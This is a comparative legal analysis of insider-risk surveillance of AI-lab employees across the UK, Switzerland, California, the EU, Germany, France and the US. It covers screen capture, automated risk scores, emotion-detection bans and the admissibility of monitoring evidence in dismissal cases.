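The UK government's Plan to Make Work Pay, its program of employment reforms, says that employers should consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives about introducing surveillance technology. The government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper open from July 8 to September 30, reopened the question of whether to legislate at all. The proposals cover England, Wales and Scotland.

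| Option | What it would mean for a London lab | Main weakness the government identified |
|---|---|---|
| A. Statutory code of practice, with guidance | A tribunal could adjust compensation by up to 25% if the lab unreasonably ignored the code | Employees could use it only as part of another claim, such as unfair dismissal |
| B. Legal duty to consult and negotiate | The lab would have to seek agreement before introducing or significantly changing a tool | Companies often introduce tools through pilots and updates, so it may be unclear when the duty applies |
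| C. Guidance alone | No new legal obligation | Employers that already ignore good practice could ignore this too |

Only option B would fulfil the promise in the plan. As described, it would still let an employer go ahead without agreement, so it would resemble French consultation more than German co-determination. The paper also includes a question on whether employers should need agreement in specified high-risk cases, which would go further than option B.

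The UK government said it had no settled preference and that doing nothing remained possible. It also acknowledged that the evidence is uneven. Estimates of how common workplace monitoring has been since the pandemic range from 20% to 85%, probably in part because surveys define it differently. None of the options is currently law. The government has promised to publish a response after analyzing the submissions, but set no date in the paper.

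Existing consultation rights are limited. At companies with at least 50 employees, 2% of the workforce (subject to a minimum number of people) can request information and consultation arrangements, but these generally do not cover the routine adoption of new technology.

Union recognition would not necessarily change this. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 Google DeepMind employees in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, largely because of the company's defense work. A union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure can bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but over monitoring only if the employer agrees. Under Option B, the lab would have to negotiate with a recognized union before introducing screen capture or risk scores.

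### Switzerland's ban on monitoring behavior

Article 26 of Ordinance 3 to the Swiss Labor Act prohibits systems intended to monitor employees' behavior at their workstations. If an employer needs a monitoring system for another reason, it must design and position the system so that it does not harm employees' health or freedom of movement.

This rule protects AI researchers from behavior monitoring just as it protects other employees. The Labor Act, in full the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesgesetz über die Arbeit in Industrie, Gewerbe und Handel* (1964), exempts people who do scientific work or hold senior management positions from most of its provisions. But Article 3a keeps the Act's health protection rules in force for both groups, and Article 26 of the ordinance implements those rules.

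The exception for other purposes is broad enough to cover much of an insider-risk program. Swiss courts allow monitoring for security, work planning and checks on the quality or quantity of work, if the system is proportionate and employees know about it beforehand. In 2009, for example, the Federal Supreme Court accepted a camera in a shop's cash room, partly because it filmed employees only occasionally and briefly.

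An employer can lose the benefit of this exception, as happened in the Federal Administrative Court's *A-3323/2024* (2025). Supervisors at swisstopo, the federal mapping agency, suspected a topographer of recording false working hours. They compared the recorded hours with the output of the mapping software, minute by minute, first retrospectively for seven months and then, with the topographer's knowledge, for about five more. The agency dismissed the topographer in April 2024.

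The court held that the comparison was disproportionate, though not unlawful in itself. The software did not record other work, such as research or helping colleagues, and the agency could have tried ending remote work first. One supervisor had also told the topographer, in German, "I want to know what you do when." The court refused to rely on the results and found the dismissal abusive.

The supervisors had asked the topographer to hand over complete computer logs. The Federal Administrative Court regarded such logs as unlawful behavior monitoring because they trace everything an employee does on a computer. This matters to a lab in Zurich because standard security software can record every program and file on a laptop. A log limited to who opened the model weights is much easier to defend.

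Article 328b of the Swiss Code of Obligations separately limits employers to processing employee data that concerns the person's suitability for the job or is necessary to carry out the employment contract. The contract cannot change this rule to the employee's disadvantage, so a signed policy has less effect than in California. Logs of an engineer's access to model weights relate directly to the engineer's work, unlike an image of the engineer's bank account.

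The Swiss Data Protection Act applies as well. Prinz and Dehmelt, in *Überwachung von Mitarbeitenden*, stress its requirements of transparency and a fixed purpose, and report that the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs recommends a written plan of how a system works and when it records. Unlike GDPR fines, fines under this Act fall mainly on the individuals responsible. They can reach 250,000 francs, for example when someone deliberately fails to give people the required information.

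### The 2013 spyware ruling

The leading Swiss case on screen capture is BGE 139 II 7, which the Federal Supreme Court decided on January 17, 2013. A regional civil protection organization in the canton of Ticino suspected its chief instructor of using a work computer for private purposes. The organization secretly installed spyware that recorded websites and emails for more than three months and took screenshots at regular intervals. The images included online banking, private messages and confidential material from the instructor's role on a municipal council, according to the court's press release, *Licenciement immédiat injustifié à l'issue d'une surveillance informatique* (Tribunal fédéral, 2013).

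The spyware confirmed the suspicion. The instructor had spent more than 20% of working time on the internet, and 70% of that time was unrelated to the job, according to Winston & Strawn's *Use of Spyware on Employees’ Computers Found Violation of Swiss Law* (2013). The organization dismissed the instructor immediately.

The court nevertheless ruled for the instructor. It held that the spyware was equivalent to a system intended mainly to monitor behavior, which Article 26 prohibits, and was in any case disproportionate. The employer could have blocked websites or analyzed web and email use under the data protection commissioner's rules. Because these lawful methods were available, the court excluded the evidence, which left the immediate dismissal without a basis. The employer was a public body, but Article 26 applies to private companies too.

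### Screen capture in London and Zurich

Suppose the lab installs a tool that captures the full screen of every research laptop once a minute. The lab wants to catch anyone copying unreleased research by hand, and it tells staff about the tool in advance.

In London, the lab must write an impact assessment and show that less intrusive controls would not work. The tool would probably fail as designed, because it records private messages and hours of ordinary work to protect a few documents. The lab could fix most of these problems by capturing only windows that display those documents. Since the images may still show messages, the lab should also tell users that it may intercept their communications.

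In Zurich, a court could easily treat the original tool as behavior monitoring despite its security purpose, because a minute-by-minute record of the whole screen shows when each researcher works, pauses or reads the news. Announcing the tool would remove the secrecy present in the Ticino case, but the observation would still be continuous. The narrower version has a reasonable chance of falling under the security exception, provided that managers cannot use the images to check how people spend their time.

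| Version of the tool | London | Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| Full screens of all researchers, announced | Probably disproportionate | Probably prohibited as behavior monitoring |
| Only windows showing listed secret documents, announced | Defensible with evidence of a real risk | Defensible if the lab uses the images only for security |
| Full screen of one suspect, in secret, for two weeks | Possible in an exceptional case, with safeguards | Very likely unlawful, and a court may exclude the images |

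The two countries differ most over secret monitoring. If logs show that an engineer has repeatedly opened model weights without a work reason, the London office may be able to secretly capture that engineer's screen for a short period. It would need senior approval and a general warning to staff beforehand, and it should set the tool to avoid personal email.

The Zurich office could argue that theft of model weights is far more serious than the wasted working time in the Ticino case, and that it needs the images for security. This might affect the court's view of proportionality, but it does not clearly overcome the court's first objection, that secret spyware is a prohibited type of system. No Swiss court is known to have decided whether an employer may use such spyware to investigate a suspected theft of AI models. The safer course is to cut off the engineer's access, preserve the access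 logs the lab already holds lawfully, and ask the police to carry out any secret surveillance.

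## Automated risk scores and emotion detection

Insider-risk software can combine access logs and other records into a risk score for each employee. Most of the people it flags are probably innocent, even if the software is accurate. Several newer laws therefore regulate what an employer may do with a score, and two of them ban software that infers employees' emotions.

### How software builds a score

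The software first builds a statistical baseline of normal activity for an account or for people in similar jobs. Suppose an engineer usually opens about 20 restricted files a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the daily count varies) of 5.

The software then measures deviation from the baseline. One day the engineer opens 40 files, 4 standard deviations above normal, and works 2 standard deviations later than usual. The engineer sends nothing to an unfamiliar destination, so that measure scores 0.

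The next step is to weight these numbers. If the security team gives file access a weight of 0.5, working hours 0.2 and destinations 0.3, the score is (0.5 × 4) + (0.2 × 2) + (0.3 × 0) = 2.4. If the team has set the alert threshold at 2, an analyst then gets an alert.

Real tools use more signals and often set the weights with machine learning, but a company has very few confirmed thieves to learn from. The score measures how unusual someone's behavior is, so an engineer covering for a sick colleague could also score 2.4. Raising the threshold to 3 would remove that alert, but it would also make it easier to miss a thief who takes a few extra files each day.

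### Why most flags fall on innocent people

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, 5 of whom are stealing secrets. Its software flags 90% of the thieves and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. These figures are assumed because no AI lab is known to have published its own, and they are fairly generous to the software.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 99.9 | 4,895.1 | 4,995 |
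| Total | 104.4 | 4,895.6 | 5,000 |

Only 4.5 of the 104.4 flagged people are thieves, or about 4%. The software wrongly flags just 2% of innocent people, but they outnumber thieves by almost a thousand to one. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

The score is still useful because the flag raises the chance that this employee is a thief to about 43 times the original 0.1%. That is a good reason for an analyst to check this person's logs first, but it is far too weak to justify suspending them.

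A second check helps if it draws on different evidence. Suppose the analyst checks whether the person's project explains the access, and finds that it doesn't for 80% of the thieves but only 5% of the innocent. That leaves 3.6 thieves and about 5 innocent people, so someone flagged by both checks is still slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty.

Automatic action on a flag can also be hard to undo. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, describes a worker named Diallo whose employer's computer system ended his contract by mistake. The system locked him out, and the company had him escorted from the building. It took three weeks to discover that a laid-off manager had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new system. Diallo lost three weeks' pay, found that colleagues had become distant, and eventually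 left.

### California's SB 947

SB 947, which takes effect on July 1, 2027, regulates automated decision systems, meaning software whose output, such as a score or recommendation, assists or replaces a human decision and materially affects people. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), excludes databases and some security tools (spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, and identity and access management tools) from the definition.

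The law therefore does not cover a plain access log for model weights or a system that grants or refuses access to a folder. Behavior analytics and data loss prevention software are not on the list. A lab could argue that a score does not materially affect anyone if it only determines which alerts an analyst reads first. That argument is much weaker once the people deciding whether to discipline someone see the score.

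The main rules depend on how heavily the employer relies on the software:

- An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone.
- If it relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. The evidence can include personnel files, work product or witness interviews.
- If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

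The statute does not define "primarily". Once someone shows that the employer used such a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. A lab should therefore record what besides the score convinced the decision-maker.

The corroboration rule is weaker in the final text than in earlier versions of the bill, which required an independent investigation. The reviewer can now use the same data that produced the score. By rereading the log, a reviewer could confirm that the engineer opened 40 files but not learn why. A lab that wants to avoid dismissing innocent people needs different evidence, even though the statute does not require it.

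An employer that relied primarily on the system must give the employee a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must disclose that reliance, confirm that a human corroborated the output, name a contact and explain that retaliation is illegal. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used. The drafts would also have required a copy of up to 12 months of data, the vendor's name and any impact assessment. Employers objected that these disclosures could expose confidential investigations, and the legislature removed those requirements.

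SB 947 also bans employers from using an automated decision system to break labor or civil rights laws, to infer a protected characteristic such as religion or disability, or to "predict and take adverse action against" workers for exercising their legal rights. The last ban would cover a lab that used software to predict who would join a union and then dismissed those workers. It may not cover prediction alone, because the phrase joins the two acts with "and", but federal labor law might.

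### The ban on predicting behavior that did not survive

The final text of SB 947 dropped a ban on "predictive behavior analysis" of workers, which was the most important change for insider-risk programs. The March 2026 version defined the term to include predicting or inferring workers' behavior, beliefs, intentions or emotional state. By June the ban applied only where the employer intended to use the analysis in an employment-related decision, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026).

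The March version could have made risk scores unlawful in San Francisco. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026) described the ban as aimed at tools that claim to predict, among other things, the likelihood of misconduct. Employers argued that the ban would cover legitimate software, such as the tools banks use to assess fraud risk, which also detect staff misconduct.

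The bill's union sponsors replied that workers should not face discipline for things they have not done. They pointed to Teramind, a monitoring vendor, which they said offers algorithms that flag workers as likely to steal based on their debts or spending habits. Such a flag is much more troubling than one for copying model weights, because it is based on an employee's personal circumstances rather than conduct at work. The legislature could have banned scores based on personal circumstances and allowed those based on conduct, but it dropped the ban altogether. A score based on debts now has to comply with privacy and discrimination law and the rules on human review.

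Employers won other concessions. Drafts covered independent contractors, but the final law protects only employees. Its exemption for federal defense and aerospace work is much like the one in AB 1331, and it also exempts workers whose union contract clearly waives the law and protects them in other ways.

The bill lets the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors seek penalties of $500 per violation but "does not provide for a private right of action," according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). It is unclear whether employees could still seek these penalties on the state's behalf under the law that Amar Bhakta used to sue Apple.

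Discrimination law already applies to automated risk scores. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes that California's civil rights regulations on automated employment decisions took effect in October 2025. A lab worried about foreign espionage might give extra weight to calls abroad or trips to a particular country. That could flag employees born there far more often than their colleagues, even if the software doesn't use nationality as an input.

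### The privacy agency's rules from January 2027

The California Privacy Protection Agency has its own rules on automated decision-making technology, and companies already using it must comply by January 1, 2027. The rules apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision, such as suspending, demoting or dismissing someone. They protect contractors as well as employees.

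A lab is not subject to these rules if a person has a real role in the decision. That person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the outcome, so a manager who approves 104 suspensions in an afternoon would not qualify.

Where the rules apply, the lab must explain the system to people before using it on them. It must also let them opt out, but for a dismissal it can instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. After the system has been used, they can ask how it reached its result.

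Security exceptions similar to those for sensitive data limit what these explanations must include. A company may leave out information that would weaken its defenses against data breaches, illegal acts or physical danger, and it can also withhold trade secrets. A lab could therefore describe its score in general terms and keep the weights and threshold secret, but it could not hide that software makes the decision.

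When Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 in 2025, he wrote that the state should first see how well the privacy agency's rules worked. Uber and Lyft later argued that SB 947 would duplicate those rules, but the two overlap only partly. If a manager studies a score carefully and then relies on it more than on anything else, SB 947 applies but the agency's rules probably do not. SB 947 expressly leaves the agency's rules in place, so a lab covered by both must comply with both.

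### AB 1883 and employees' emotions

Starting January 1, 2027, California's AB 1883 prohibits employers from using a workplace surveillance tool that uses AI to recognize, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data. GovBuddy's copy of the final text defines neural data as information generated by measuring the activity of someone's nervous system, such as readings from a headset. The ban on inferring emotions matters more for AI labs, because none is known to collect neural data from staff for security.

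The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, but penalties could add up if officials count violations per employee or per use, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026). For a tool that scans 1,000 employees every working day for a year, the total could be $500,000 if officials count each employee once, or about $125 million if they count every scan.

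The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports that amendments removed employees' right to sue, but the final text still mentions an employee recovering a penalty. Courts may have to decide what claims, if any, employees can still bring.

The exemption for federal defense and aerospace work is as narrow as AB 1331's. A lab could not use a single Pentagon contract to justify scanning the emotions of its whole staff.

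The wording on safety is less clear. The statute does not prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. A lab might read this as allowing any tool that serves safety, and argue that keeping a dangerous model from people who would misuse it is a safety purpose. Barnes & Thornburg reads it more narrowly, as allowing safety tools only if they do not infer emotions or collect neural data. The April draft clearly had that meaning, which also better fits a law meant to ban these uses.

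Earlier versions of AB 1883 covered much more, including several restrictions that are not in the final law. A version from May still barred employers from using surveillance tools to infer protected activity or draw conclusions from a person's gait, according to an analysis for the Assembly floor vote. The bill had also limited facial recognition to unlocking devices and entering secure areas.

Employers' strongest argument was against the ban on inferring protected activity. According to the Assembly privacy committee's April analysis of AB 1883, business groups said that a security camera cannot switch itself off during a strike, and that cybersecurity programs already cover company email in which employees may discuss protected activity. The sponsors responded by citing Perceptyx, which they said offered a "union vulnerability index" showing which groups of workers were most likely to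 unionize. Both sides had a point. The draft could have covered cameras that filmed a strike by chance, but a rule against deliberately using software to find organizers would have avoided that problem. Without such a rule, employees depend mainly on federal labor law and the narrower ban in SB 947.

On emotion detection, business groups wanted to keep tools that detect shouting or calls for help, and tools that identify theft or suspicious people on the premises. The sponsors replied that emotion software can misread cultural differences in how people express themselves. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, argued that other methods would work just as well. The legislature sided with the unions on this point.

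### GDPR Article 22

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Dismissal clearly has such an effect, and suspension very likely does. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the person must still be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene.

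The EU Court of Justice's ruling in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023) made it much harder for a lab to avoid Article 22 by having a manager sign the dismissal letter. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay loans, and a bank refused one applicant after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had difficulty getting an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

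The same reasoning applies to a vendor that scores a lab's engineers. It should also apply if the lab's own security team produces the score and human resources acts on it without knowing how it works.

Human review must be more than a formality. Uber said that its staff had reviewed its decisions to close drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. A court could reach the same conclusion about a lab whose reviewers confirm every flag even though most are probably wrong.

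*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) established how much the employer must explain. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of which personal data the company had used and how, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result could be a suitable method.

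For the engineer who scored 2.4, that might mean explaining that opening 30 files instead of 40 would have lowered the score to 1.4, below the threshold. This would help an innocent engineer contest the flag, but a thief could use it to avoid being flagged. The court held that a company claiming trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the interests. A lab can avoid much of this conflict by using scores only to direct its analysts' attention and basing any dismissal on evidence it can show the employee.

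### The AI Act's rules for workplaces

The EU's AI Act treats software intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behavior as high-risk. A risk score for engineers very probably falls in this category, which has no general exception for security tools. The Act exempts some systems that perform only minor tasks, but never those that profile people.

An employer that buys a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. Before using the system, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. The employer only has to inform them under this rule, but a German works council can also demand an agreement.

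An AI lab that builds its own scoring tool has extra duties because the Act also treats the lab as the tool's provider. The lab must manage the tool's risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, design the tool so that people can oversee it, and register it in an EU database.

These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027. The GDPR applies to risk scores in the meantime.

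Since February 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the financial risk is far greater than under AB 1883.

### Looser rules in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A London lab may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most legal bases, including ordinary legitimate interests. It must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask.

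UK data protection law still sets strict conditions on fully automated significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or union membership. A company also may not make any fully automated significant decision if it relies on the new "recognised legitimate interests" basis, which covers the investigation of crime. A London lab that uses this basis to investigate a suspected theft therefore needs a person to decide whether to dismiss the suspect. Even where data protection law allows automated dismissal, an employee can claim unfair dismissal if the employer did not investigate properly.

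The UK has no ban on emotion recognition at work, but such a tool would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

### A tool that reads resentment in Slack

Suppose the seven-office lab wants an AI model to read Slack messages and score each employee for resentment. Security specialists have long treated resentment as a warning sign of sabotage, but it is much more common than sabotage. If 10% of the 5,000 staff sounded resentful in a given month, the tool would flag 500 people, many of whom might only be complaining about their hours.

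Under AB 1883, the tool would be unlawful in San Francisco from January 1, 2027, because it collects employees' communications and uses AI to infer an emotional state. AB 1883 does not require the inference to come from any particular kind of data.

The EU's workplace ban on emotion recognition depends on the type of data a system uses. The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing patterns. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines apply this limit to the workplace ban and give analysis of written text as an example of what the ban does not cover. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the article containing the ban does not mention biometric data, but the lab could reasonably rely on the guidelines for now.

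| Tool | EU ban | California ban |
|---|---|---|
| AI that infers resentment from the text of messages | No, under the Commission's guidelines | Yes |
| AI that infers stress from typing rhythm | Yes | Yes |
| AI that infers anger from voices on calls | Yes | Yes |
| A fixed list of hostile words, without AI | No | Probably not |
| A headset that measures concentration from brain activity | Only if it infers an emotion | Yes, if it uses AI |

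Even if the EU ban did not cover the Slack tool, using it in Dublin would very likely fail the GDPR's necessity test. The lab would be reading everyone's private messages, some of which reveal depression or union activity, to find an emotion that most thieves may never express in writing. The tool would also be high-risk under the AI Act from December 2027. In Zurich, it would probably count as prohibited behavior monitoring.

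The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) described the California laws as the first of their kind in the country. New York has no comparable ban that would protect the lab's staff there. Federal labor law would still be a serious obstacle to detecting resentment, because employees often express it while discussing pay and workloads with colleagues.

California's ban leaves some borderline cases. HR Dive reports that Burger King has introduced an AI assistant in employees' headsets that can identify phrases associated with friendliness. A company could argue that such software counts words without judging anyone's mood, although that argument is weak if managers treat the result as a measure of mood. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a sentiment chart for a whole department. The statute refers to "an individual's emotional state", but the software may have to score each person's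 messages to calculate an average.

General-purpose AI can create the same problem by accident. A lab might ask a language model to search Slack for the source of a leak, as OpenAI reportedly does, and the model's summary might describe one engineer as bitter about a missed promotion. The lab did not intend to detect emotions and could argue that it used the tool only to trace a document. It would be safer to instruct the model to report who had access to the document and who shared it, and to remove any comments on employees' moods before an analyst sees the summary.

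## Investigating a suspected employee and using the evidence

Once an analyst has checked a flag and found no innocent explanation, the company moves from monitoring all staff to investigating one person. In Europe, it may use methods that would be unlawful against the whole staff if it has specific grounds for suspicion. It also has to plan for a lawsuit, because a judge may refuse to consider evidence that the company gathered unlawfully. German, French and American judges differ considerably on when to exclude such evidence.

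### Germany's requirement of documented suspicion

Section 26 of Germany's *Federal Data Protection Act* (2017) requires documented facts before an employer processes an employee's data to detect a crime at work. The company should write those facts down before it acts, because a note written a week later looks like an after-the-fact justification.

In *Außerordentliche Kündigung* (2017), a case about a private detective, the Federal Labor Court held that covert surveillance can be lawful even if the suspected conduct is not a crime, provided that facts point to a serious breach of duty. A researcher who shows an unreleased model to a friend may not have committed a crime, but has probably breached the employment contract seriously enough to meet this standard.

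A high risk score is unlikely to meet this standard by itself, since most of the people it flags are probably innocent.

According to slides published by Universität Göttingen, a January 2019 Federal Labor Court ruling allows milder, open checks without prior suspicion, especially if they follow abstract criteria and do not single anyone out. The same ruling let an employer open company-laptop files that the employee had not marked as private.

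### The keylogger and the factory gate

The Federal Labor Court's best-known ruling on computer monitoring concerned a web developer at a German IT company. In April 2015 the company, which banned private internet use, told its staff by email that it would log and save all internet traffic. It asked anyone who disagreed to object, and nobody did. The company then installed a keylogger on the developer's computer to record every keystroke and take regular screenshots.

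The company concluded that the developer had spent a lot of time programming and playing a science-fiction game and handling email for a relative's business. The developer admitted to about three hours on the game over several months and at most ten minutes a day on the emails. Schreiner (2018) reports in *Evidence from long-term keylogger surveillance cannot be used in a dismissal lawsuit* that the company dismissed the developer, who sued and won in every court.

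The Federal Labor Court ruled in July 2017 that judges could not use the keylogger data. The company had no concrete suspicion when it installed the software, and the court considered the intrusion comparable to constant video surveillance. The company could not rely on its email either, because the email had mentioned internet traffic but not keystrokes, and the court's annual report for 2017 adds that failing to object is not the same as consenting. The only remaining ground was the minor private use that the developer had admitted, which was not enough for dismissal. Schreiner notes that the court would have allowed a check of the browser history even without suspicion.

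Six years later, in *Offene Videoüberwachung* (2023), the Federal Labor Court sided with an employer that may well have broken data protection law. The employer, a foundry, accused a team spokesperson of entering the site before an overtime shift in June 2018, leaving before it started and still expecting to be paid. After an anonymous tip, the company looked at recordings from a clearly visible camera at the gate. It dismissed the employee in October 2019.

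Two lower courts ruled for the employee, partly because they would not consider the footage. The Federal Labor Court sent the case back and told the lower court to consider it if necessary. The court reasoned that the GDPR's duty to delete unlawfully processed data has an exception for legal claims, so a judge may sometimes use data that the employer should not have collected. A judge must exclude evidence only where the employee's fundamental rights strictly require it, and they normally do not if the employee sees a camera and deliberately breaks the contract anyway. The court summarized this as "Datenschutz ist kein Tatenschutz" (roughly, "data protection does not protect wrongdoing"), a phrase that German employers now like to quote.

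The rulings are consistent because the employers monitored in very different ways. The developer didn't know about the keylogger, which recorded everything typed all day. The foundry worker walked past an obvious camera that filmed people for a few seconds. The seriousness of the conduct doesn't explain why the rulings differed, since private gaming at work is deliberate misconduct too.

A log of who opens model weights, if the lab has told its staff about it, looks much more like the camera at the gate. In the Federal Labor Court's *2 AZR 297/22* (2023), a parallel case decided on the same day, the disputed evidence also included electronic attendance records, so the reasoning is not limited to video. All-day screen capture is harder to classify, even when the lab announces it. The court said that evidence might be excluded if it came from open, permanent surveillance that leaves employees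 nowhere to retreat, or from cameras in toilets and changing rooms.

The 2023 ruling also held that a works agreement between an employer and its works council cannot restrict what evidence a court may consider. The foundry had promised its works council in 2007 that it would not evaluate attendance data about individuals. A lab in Munich that breaks a similar promise could probably use the data as evidence, but it could still face an injunction or a damages claim.

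The Federal Constitutional Court declined to review the decision in February 2024. A month later, Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, refused to let a landlord use footage from hidden cameras aimed at tenants' front doors (*VI ZR 1370/20*, 2024). So the more generous approach to open monitoring has not made secret recordings safe to rely on as evidence. Secret monitoring can also cost employers money. In July 2024 the Federal Labor Court awarded €1,500 to an employee whose employer had sent detectives to check whether an illness was genuine.

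### France's balancing test

French courts used to distinguish between unlawful and unfair evidence. Judges could sometimes accept evidence that was merely unlawful, such as footage from a camera the employer had not properly declared, but they always rejected evidence that a party had obtained unfairly, through a trick or secretly.

France's highest court for civil cases, the Court of Cassation, gave up this distinction on December 22, 2023. A company had secretly recorded two meetings with a sales manager, in which the manager allegedly refused to report on sales activity, and then dismissed the manager for serious misconduct. An appeals court in Orléans threw out the transcripts because the company had obtained them unfairly. The Court of Cassation's *Arrêt n° 673 B+R* (2023) set that decision aside. Judges must now, when a party asks, weigh the right to prove a claim against the rights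 that the evidence infringes. They may admit the evidence if:

- it is indispensable for proving the claim;
- the intrusion is strictly proportionate to the aim.

The court changed the rule partly because it could leave a party with no way to prove a valid claim. It also reasoned that the European Court of Human Rights does not automatically exclude unfair evidence, that French criminal courts already accepted such evidence from private individuals, and that unfair evidence was hard to distinguish from unlawful evidence.

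Courts can reject a secret recording that is not "indispensable" to proving a claim. FGTA-FO's *Veille juridique du 21 novembre au 4 décembre 2025* (2025), a union bulletin, describes a November 2025 ruling against an employee who had secretly recorded an employer to prove disability discrimination. The court rejected the recording as unnecessary because the employee had other evidence pointing to discrimination. A court could reject a lab's secret recording for the same reason if the lab had clear access logs.

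In the French case closest to a theft of AI secrets, the Court of Cassation's *Soc. 25 sept. 2024, FS-B, n° 23-13.992* (2024), an employer opened five USB sticks that it had found in an employee's office, not connected to a company computer. They held copies of the company's manufacturing processes. Opening them infringed the employee's privacy, but the court still admitted the evidence, as CGT Santé's *Preuve déloyale et vie privée* (2025) reports. It helped that an expert had separated the work files from the personal ones and that the employer produced only the work files.

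By contrast, the Court of Cassation (2025) restricted the use of computer logs as evidence. An employer had matched its logs with an internal IP address to show that an employee had deleted files and sent others to a private mailbox. The court treated the address as personal data and held that using the logs this way was lawful only with the employee's consent. CMS's *Exploitation du fichier de journalisation informatique à des fins probatoires* criticizes the decision for going beyond the GDPR, and the criticism seems right, since employees can rarely consent freely.

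A case from June 2026 suggests that a lab in Paris may be able to use data as evidence in court even if it processed that data unlawfully. The bank Natixis dismissed an analyst who worked on automated trading strategies. According to Entreprendre Service Public's *GDPR violation* (2026), a French government summary, the bank said the analyst had deliberately failed phishing tests by entering abusive comments, manipulated an internal competition and installed unauthorized software. The Paris appeals court found that the bank's use of the test data broke the GDPR, but admitted the evidence because it was indispensable and proportionate. The Court of Cassation rejected the analyst's appeal without detailed reasons, so its ruling is weak authority on that point.

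The appeals court had awarded the analyst €5,000 on the assumption that a GDPR violation always causes harm. Lefebvre Dalloz (2026) explains that the Court of Cassation overturned the award because an employee must prove actual material or moral damage.

A French employer that wins its case with unlawful evidence can still be prosecuted for how it collected that evidence. Expertises' *Moyens de preuve illicites, collecte de données et responsabilité pénale* (2024) warns that collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means is a crime. The maximum penalty for an individual is five years in prison and a €300,000 fine.

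### Evidence, polygraphs and outside investigators in the United States

American courts exclude evidence mainly to deter illegal searches by the police, a reason that does not apply to private employers. Most employees in San Francisco and New York also work "at will", so the company can dismiss them without proof of misconduct, but not for an illegal reason such as retaliation.

The federal Wiretap Act bars courts from using unlawfully intercepted phone calls and spoken conversations, though not emails or chats. In civil cases, California's Penal Code excludes evidence from illegal wiretapping and recording. For most other evidence, the employer's main risk is a lawsuit. Under federal law, someone whose messages a company unlawfully intercepts can claim at least $10,000.

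Evidence of misconduct that a company discovers after dismissing an employee can still reduce what it owes them. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an employee who alleged age discrimination had copied confidential documents before being dismissed. The US Supreme Court let the claim go ahead, but held that such an employee will generally not get the job back and will lose back pay from the date the employer found out.

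The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test, except when investigating a specific loss, such as theft, industrial espionage or sabotage. To use this exception, a lab must show that the employee had access to the stolen property and that the lab reasonably suspects them of involvement. If 200 people can open a lab's model weights, the lab could not test all of them because of their access alone.

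The lab must give the employee a written statement at least 48 hours before the test, not counting weekends and holidays, and keep a copy for three years. The statement must identify the loss, the employee's access and the basis for the suspicion. The employee may refuse the test or stop it at any time. The lab may not dismiss someone over the result or a refusal without additional evidence, which can include the facts behind its original suspicion.

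The exception covers only polygraphs. The Act also counts voice stress analyzers and similar devices as lie detectors, so using software to detect deception in someone's voice during an interview would probably be illegal. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "periodic personnel integrity testing", but a lab in San Francisco could not use routine polygraphs for this.

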